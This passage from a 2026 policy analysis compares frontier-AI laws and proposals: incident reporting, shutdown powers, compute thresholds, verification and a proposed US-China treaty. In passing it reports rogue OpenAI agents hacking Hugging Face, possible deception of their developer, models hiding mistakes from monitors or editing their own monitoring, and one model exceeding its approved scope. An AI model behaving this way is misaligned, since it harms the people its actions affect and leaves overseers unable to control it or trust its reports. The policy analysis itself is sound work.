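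California and Illinois would cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the model put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. None of the American recipients of the report could order the developer to suspend the model. The European Commission could, but it is the recipient least likely to hear quickly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

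Even this much might not apply in Europe if the developer had never released the model. The AI Act's duties for models generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and a prototype that stays inside an American company may never reach the market. SB 53 covers unreleased models better because its definition of an incident does not depend on release, and its report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

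### Disclosure as evidence for control rules

Someone has to know about an incident before an official can order a shutdown over it, and writing a good standard requires knowing about many incidents. For instance, a legislator who knew about OpenAI's 35-second halt but not about the company's slow response in September would regulate the wrong step.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had to gather this kind of evidence by other means. His office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then subpoenaed details of its model security, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* on October 2. In mid-November Bonta sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can obtain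 much more information than an incident report provides, but the investigator has to know that there is something to ask about. In this case, that meant the lawsuit came four months after the intrusion.

Disclosure also lets people outside government test a company's claims. In May, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which METR could do only because there was a report to read. No regulator then had to act on METR's criticism, which is the usual weakness of evidence when no rule requires a response to it.

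### What the first year of SB 53 showed

Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the last months of SB 53's first year. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether the law required a report on any of them. The state had already said that the best-known case, the Hugging Face attack, did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

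The state's reading is defensible, since the attack injured nobody and whether the agents deceived OpenAI is debatable. But a system for reporting loss of control is not collecting the evidence it was meant to collect if it does not cover the year's most important case. Most of what the public knows about the July incident comes from what the two companies chose to publish and from investigators who were given access by OpenAI.

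*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem that SB 53 is supposed to solve. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they respond to AI too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

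Singer and colleagues conclude that the law is a critical first step, but that California still needs to strengthen the field of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. They also expect some early administrative choices to shape the system for years, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming reports.

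That seems right, and it implies that the "verify" half is the weak one. The Office of Emergency Services can review what companies send, but SB 53 does not give it a power to inspect their systems. (The people who understand this subject are few and mobile. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. All three did their work on it before moving.)

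The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, is more satisfied with the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, concludes from the laws in all three states that mandated transparency is "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Bailey also values the laws for holding developers to their safety commitments. The Zero Energy result supports his point about speed, but that point is a weaker objection to rules that require an outcome than to rules that fix technical details.

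Both reports came out before official figures were available. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. If the state's reading of the threshold holds, the first annual report could cover very few incidents.

### Disclosure in place of limits

California adopted SB 53 as a fallback after SB 1047 was vetoed. SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", which is a little harsh, since the law also fines companies that don't carry out those intentions. New York also dropped its audit requirement, after months of negotiation and heavy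 lobbying.

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it changes behavior even when the law sets no limit on what a company may do. A company that has to publish its plan will want one it can defend, customers and insurers can compare plans, and a court in a negligence case can ask why the company did less than its competitors. All this depends on outsiders who can understand the documents and have a reason to act on them. A hospital can use the documents to choose an AI model, but people harmed by a model that a company uses only internally have no such choice and may never have heard of the company. Disclosure is therefore a poorer substitute for limits on internal use than for limits on products.

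Disclosure may also delay limits if lawmakers can point to a published framework and say they have dealt with the problem, though the history so far suggests that the delay is smaller than one might fear. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which led two months later to recommendations that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and allow emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

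Several of these ideas were in the bill Newsom had vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, called it a "'Welcome to the team' situation". But a dramatic incident changed minds, and SB 53 had not brought it to light. It would be risky to rely on the next failure to be as visible and do as little harm.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on December 7, would put some of the recommendations into law. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one death or serious injury. The lower threshold would not have covered what happened in July, because nobody was hurt, but the bill would also require companies to report incidents of that kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill, provided its technical problems are fixed, because he thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been. The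 bill cannot move forward until the legislature returns in January.

### The incentive not to look

If a report can lead to a shutdown, a company has a reason to avoid discovering incidents it would have to report. SB 53's reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the AI Kill Switch Act's would start when a company becomes aware of one, so a developer can avoid triggering either by not monitoring its systems.

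Suppose a company is deciding whether to monitor its internal agents more closely. There is a 20% chance that the agents are hiding something. If the company finds it, it must report it, and half of such reports lead to a suspension that costs $500 million. If the company doesn't look, there is a 10% chance that the problem comes out anyway, at a cost of $1 billion.

- Looking costs 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 million = $50 million on average.
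- Not looking costs 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $20 million on average.

So the company saves $30 million by staying ignorant. The 20% appears on both lines, so the choice would be the same even if hidden problems were much more common. The choice depends on how often a report leads to a suspension. With these numbers, the company would look for problems only if it expected fewer than one in five reports to lead to a suspension. Harm to other people enters the calculation only through the billion dollars, and a company might not expect to pay for all of that harm.

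The calculation leaves out developers' good reasons to look for problems. Developers want products that work, many of their staff care about safety, and a model that hides its mistakes from the monitor also hides them from the programmers who depend on it. OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September under a policy it had set for itself. It had left its monitors off in July for reasons unrelated to the threat of a shutdown order.

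The suspension of Fable 5 in June is more worrying because it began with a report from researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Another developer could easily conclude that it is safer not to write such findings down. This effect would be hard to measure, since nobody can count the reports that were never written.

### Mandatory tests, protected reports and outside evaluators

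The most direct remedy is to take away the developer's choice by requiring it to monitor every internal agent, keep the logs for a fixed period and run specified tests on a schedule. A law could also start the reporting deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident, even if the actual developer had not. Mandatory monitoring and tests are less effective when a company complies reluctantly. It can buy a poor monitor, set the alarm threshold too high or give the work to its least experienced team, and an inspector would struggle to prove that any of this was deliberate.

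The law could instead give companies a reason to look for problems by protecting those that report promptly. American aviation has had such a scheme since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally will not fine or suspend a pilot for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days. The scheme does not protect pilots in cases involving crimes or accidents. In the example above, suppose a company that reported promptly and accepted temporary limits on the model faced a full suspension in only 10% of cases. Looking for problems would then cost the company $10 million on average, half as much as not looking.

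A pilot who reports a mistake stops being a danger when the flight ends, but an AI model may still be running after a company reports a fault in it. Protection for companies that report should therefore rule out punishment but still allow precautions. The state could promise not to fine a company that reported promptly, and to lift any suspension as soon as the company had fixed the problem, but it could not promise to leave a dangerous model running. The company should lose the protection if it reported late, concealed part of the finding, or kept reporting the same fault without repairing it.

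Confidential channels make companies more willing to describe a weakness that an attacker or competitor could exploit. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law and restricts who may read the summaries. However, this prevents the public from checking whether the office acted on a report. Combined annual figures do not help much when there are only a handful of frontier developers, because readers can guess the company from almost any detail, and the office may therefore leave the details out. Releasing the full reports after a delay, say two years, would be a reasonable compromise for flaws that the developer has fixed by then.

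Outside evaluators are the most promising remedy, since they have less reason than developers to avoid finding problems. California has begun to prepare for them without requiring any developer to hire one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved evaluators, whose criteria are due in May 2027, and that AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant to a company's liability in a later lawsuit but does not settle it. This gives careful companies a mild reason to volunteer for an audit, but other companies can decline.

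AB 1 would go further by having the state assign the evaluators, according to Newsweek. Whoever appoints them, evaluators will help only if they have access to the raw logs and a duty to tell the state what they find. Without the logs, they would have to rely on the developer's own findings, and a developer that avoids looking for problems will have none. If they report only to the company, it could keep their findings from the state.

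These remedies work better together. An outside evaluator who samples the logs makes it riskier for a company not to look for problems, because hidden ones are more likely to come out, and protection for prompt reports makes looking less risky. If the evaluator raised the chance of discovery in the example from 10% to 60%, the company would choose to look even if half of all reports still led to a suspension.

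### Federal override of state law

Congress could replace most of these duties. The Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would create a federal framework. For three years after enactment, it would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

If it became law in June 2027, California's and New York's duties would lapse to the extent that they regulate development, and the Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 could not start until June 2030. A court would have to decide how much counts as development. A framework for testing and securing unreleased models almost certainly does, but a duty to report an incident involving a model already on sale may not. General laws on negligence or computer crime should survive because they do not single out AI.

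Companies have a fair complaint about duplication. From January, a company could have to report the same event to one office in New York and two in Illinois within 72 hours, and to another in California within 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the New York law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law instead of a patchwork. The states do not object in principle to one level of government overriding another. California's SB 53 blocks new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

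SB 53 provides a better way to remove the duplication than an override. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers that follow the federal rule then count as complying with the state's. The office could designate the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) if Congress passed it with requirements that met this standard. Companies would then file one report, and the state duty would return if Congress later weakened the federal one. An override removes the state duty whether or not the federal replacement is as good.

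A federal override passed in 2027 would also end a useful comparison between states before the first audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the states as laboratories trying different approaches. Illinois will soon require audits, New York will not, and California gives companies five times as long to report as either state. Within two or three years, Congress could see whether the audits found anything the companies had missed, and whether shorter deadlines produced better warnings or only more hurried reports.

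## Who is covered, how compliance is checked, and the problem of borders

An audit or a shutdown order binds only the developers that a law covers. Lawmakers mostly identify these developers by their computing use and revenue, because these are easier to measure than what a model can do.

### Three laws, three thresholds

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026; still a bill as of December 4 |
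| Computing | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations | Worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Yearly revenue | More than $500 million from all sources, for the heavier duties | No test | At least $500 million from the covered technology |
| Capability | No test | The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold | No test, but a factor in the yearly updates |
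| Who can change the figures | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The Commission | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

Both revenue tests are set at $500 million, but they count different revenue. SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in full, counts everything the company and its affiliates earn. A company that earns more than $500 million from advertising would therefore have the heavier duties as soon as it began training its first frontier model. The Kill Switch Act would cover that company only once the AI system itself earned $500 million. An expert interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach that figure, which should reassure businesses that merely use AI.

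A revenue threshold is a good way to spare small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could spend billions of its investors' dollars on training and sell nothing. SB 53 would require it to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but not to have a safety framework or send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it. Counting a company's computing spending as well as its revenue would close this gap.

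In the EU, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. However, someone has to notice such a model before the Commission can designate it.

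### One model under all three

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and earns $2 billion a year from it. Training would take about 35 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. At an illustrative cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $70 million.

The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, because its training used five times as many operations as the European threshold. It used only half the operations needed for SB 53 to apply. It also falls $30 million short of the Kill Switch Act's threshold, but would pass it if computing time were priced at $3 an hour. If the company later used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 would apply, since it counts later training.

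All these thresholds become less effective as training methods become more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. After three years, an equally capable model would be below all three thresholds, and only a designation by the Commission could bring it under any of these laws.

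A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, because developers keep buying more computing power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one.

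A legislature has to raise its threshold as the leading developers use more computing if it wants to single them out, but lower it as methods improve if it wants to catch every model above a certain level of danger. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the law's definitions at the frontier, which will probably push the threshold up. That is reasonable for a law about publishing safety plans, but copying it into a ban would be a mistake.

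### What each check would catch

The Department of Technology must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a law covers a company. Large-scale computing is the easiest thing to verify because it needs so much equipment. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could exceed two training limits. They assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic than the example above. The last column summarizes their ratings of methods one country could use to check another.

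| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Most useful ways to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Sales records, whistleblowers, inspections |
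| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Sales records, whistleblowers, inspections |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | None |

**Records of chips and data centres** could reveal a large undeclared training run. The chips in a 100,000-chip cluster draw about 70 megawatts, which requires power lines that satellites can see, but sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Sales records can track smaller numbers of chips, but they miss smuggled ones, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These records also show only that somebody has the chips, not what the chips are computing.

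Logs could show that a declared customer service system was in fact training a new model, or that a model had edited its own monitoring, but they omit anything the developer didn't record. An inspector can check whether the logs are accurate by rerunning declared jobs and comparing the results. If inspectors reran a random 1% of jobs, a company that made one false declaration would almost always escape detection, but one that made 300 would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. SB 53 gives officials much less information. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, so a developer can comply without attaching any logs.

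**Resident auditors** can notice things that would not appear in a report, such as staff ignoring an alert, or a model that was approved for writing code starting to run experiments. Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, announced but not introduced as of September 29, would rely on them. But an AI company can rent a data centre in another country. An auditor at headquarters would miss a run there unless the law also gave auditors access to the company's cloud accounts and invoices. The agency should rotate its auditors to keep them independent.

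**Interviews** are feasible because few people can build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If 50 of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, interviewers would want to know why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb, partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. But a well-coached researcher can lie, and interviewers would miss a small group they had never heard of. The MIRI proposal also allows a researcher's home government to oversee the interview. This oversight is meant to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

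**Whistleblowers** are most useful for exposing deliberate concealment, including at military sites that inspectors cannot enter. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it in a year is about 64% if 50 people know, but under 10% if only five do. Whistleblowing cannot reveal breaches that nobody inside has noticed, and it is of little use if everyone involved believes in the project.

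The hardest breach to detect is an improvement made after training. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in a week, which is one ten-thousandth of SB 53's threshold but enough to fine-tune a model substantially. Chip records would not show this work. Logs could reveal it if the developer kept them honestly, and a resident auditor might find it among thousands of other jobs. A model can also improve without any further training if it is given better tools, better instructions or more time for each problem, so an auditor would also have to retest the whole system regularly, as staff use it.

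### The treaty proposed by MIRI researchers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a possible treaty in November 2025. No country has adopted it. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either the United States or China.

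The treaty would set four rules for training:

- Runs of up to 10²² operations need no approval.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs above 10²⁴ are banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Further training of models that already exist is banned above 10²³.

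These limits are far below those in any law discussed so far. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are under the EU's threshold, but the treaty would forbid anyone to train similar models in the future. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they wanted a margin in case better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

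Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. (The schedule in the paper's appendix is slower and leaves the smallest clusters until the second year.) Owners could keep their chips and run permitted models on them. Inspectors would watch the facilities continuously, and the technical body would approve every transfer and track new chips from the factory onward. This oversight is realistic mainly because the supply chain depends on so few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them.

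The treaty would also restrict research, probably its most controversial part. Countries would have to ban or monitor work on more efficient training of general models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. The ban on assisting prohibited research covers teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but consider them necessary, and their arithmetic supports that view. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cluster limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two, so inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers.

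A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country each year. Penalties would start with sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

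The inspection clause is seriously flawed because a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Inspections would also be too slow. A country with 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, long before inspectors arrived, so the treaty depends much more on continuous monitoring than on challenge inspections.

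Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty has many weaknesses. There was no political will for it when they wrote it. It would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. A few researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the treaty could move quickly.

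Scher and colleagues assumed that controlling training would be enough, because in August 2025 running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research substantially. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that this assumption no longer holds. A treaty written now would also have to monitor what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive and much harder.

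### What China has published

Chinese official documents treat loss of control as a serious risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are non-binding guidance. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for monitoring AI risks and supervising safety, but sets no test for whether people can control a model.

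China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China does not offer to cap training or admit foreign inspectors in any of these documents. Chinese officials would probably discuss loss of control, but the documents give little reason to think they would accept anything like the MIRI treaty.

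### Trading chips for a shared limit

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay the Institute for Law and AI published soon after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, examines what China would accept. Amodei had proposed restricting China's access to chips and also negotiating with it over dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and possibly a joint pause.

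The essay argues that these two policies conflict. With fewer chips, China's best chance of catching up is to find better methods, and AI that does AI research could help it find them. If China agreed to limit self-improvement while the United States kept restricting its chips, it would give up that chance and get nothing in return, so it would do better with no deal. LawAI therefore proposes a trade in which China accepts a ban on self-improvement and the United States gives it access to the world's chips on equal terms. Until then, the United States could keep the restrictions to bargain with. The precedent is the Cold War nuclear agreements, which left each side with roughly equal forces.

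The argument is persuasive if the Chinese government cares mostly about its position relative to the United States. If it also fears losing control of its own systems, as its documents suggest, it might accept some limits for their own sake and ask for less in return.

The harder problem is that one half of the trade is easier to check than the other. Anyone can count chips as they arrive, but a laboratory could secretly let AI systems improve their own training methods, and the new chips would help it do so faster. Nuclear negotiators had less of this problem because both sides were limiting missiles and bombers that they could count. The United States could reduce the risk by sending chips in batches, only to monitored data centres, and stopping if inspections failed, but it could not easily take back chips it had already sent.

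### When only one country acts

Without an international agreement, any national limit faces the same objection as a national ban, that if one country holds back, another will take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused completely, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries would gain only a couple of years unless they could enforce it on everyone else.

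Most rules in the current bills would cause much less delay than that. Shutdown drills, protected logs and incident reports hardly slow training. A 90-day wait before a new model is allowed to help with research would slow a company more. If the wait delayed the company by a month for each new model, and it produced two models a year, a six-month lead over a rival that did not wait would last three years. Losing that lead would be a real sacrifice, but the three years would leave time to negotiate.

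A government with a large market can also impose its rules on foreign companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) covers the European Commission's new enforcement powers, which apply mostly to developers from outside Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already put into law much of what Amodei was requesting. But Europe's power over foreign developers depends on their wanting to sell there, so it doesn't reach models they keep for internal use.

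National rules can also prepare for an international agreement. Before any limits on training, the two governments in the MIRI researchers' plan would set up secure communication channels, test ways of verifying how chips are used, and notify each other of large training runs. The United States could not reliably give such notice today, because no federal law requires developers to tell the government when they begin a large run.
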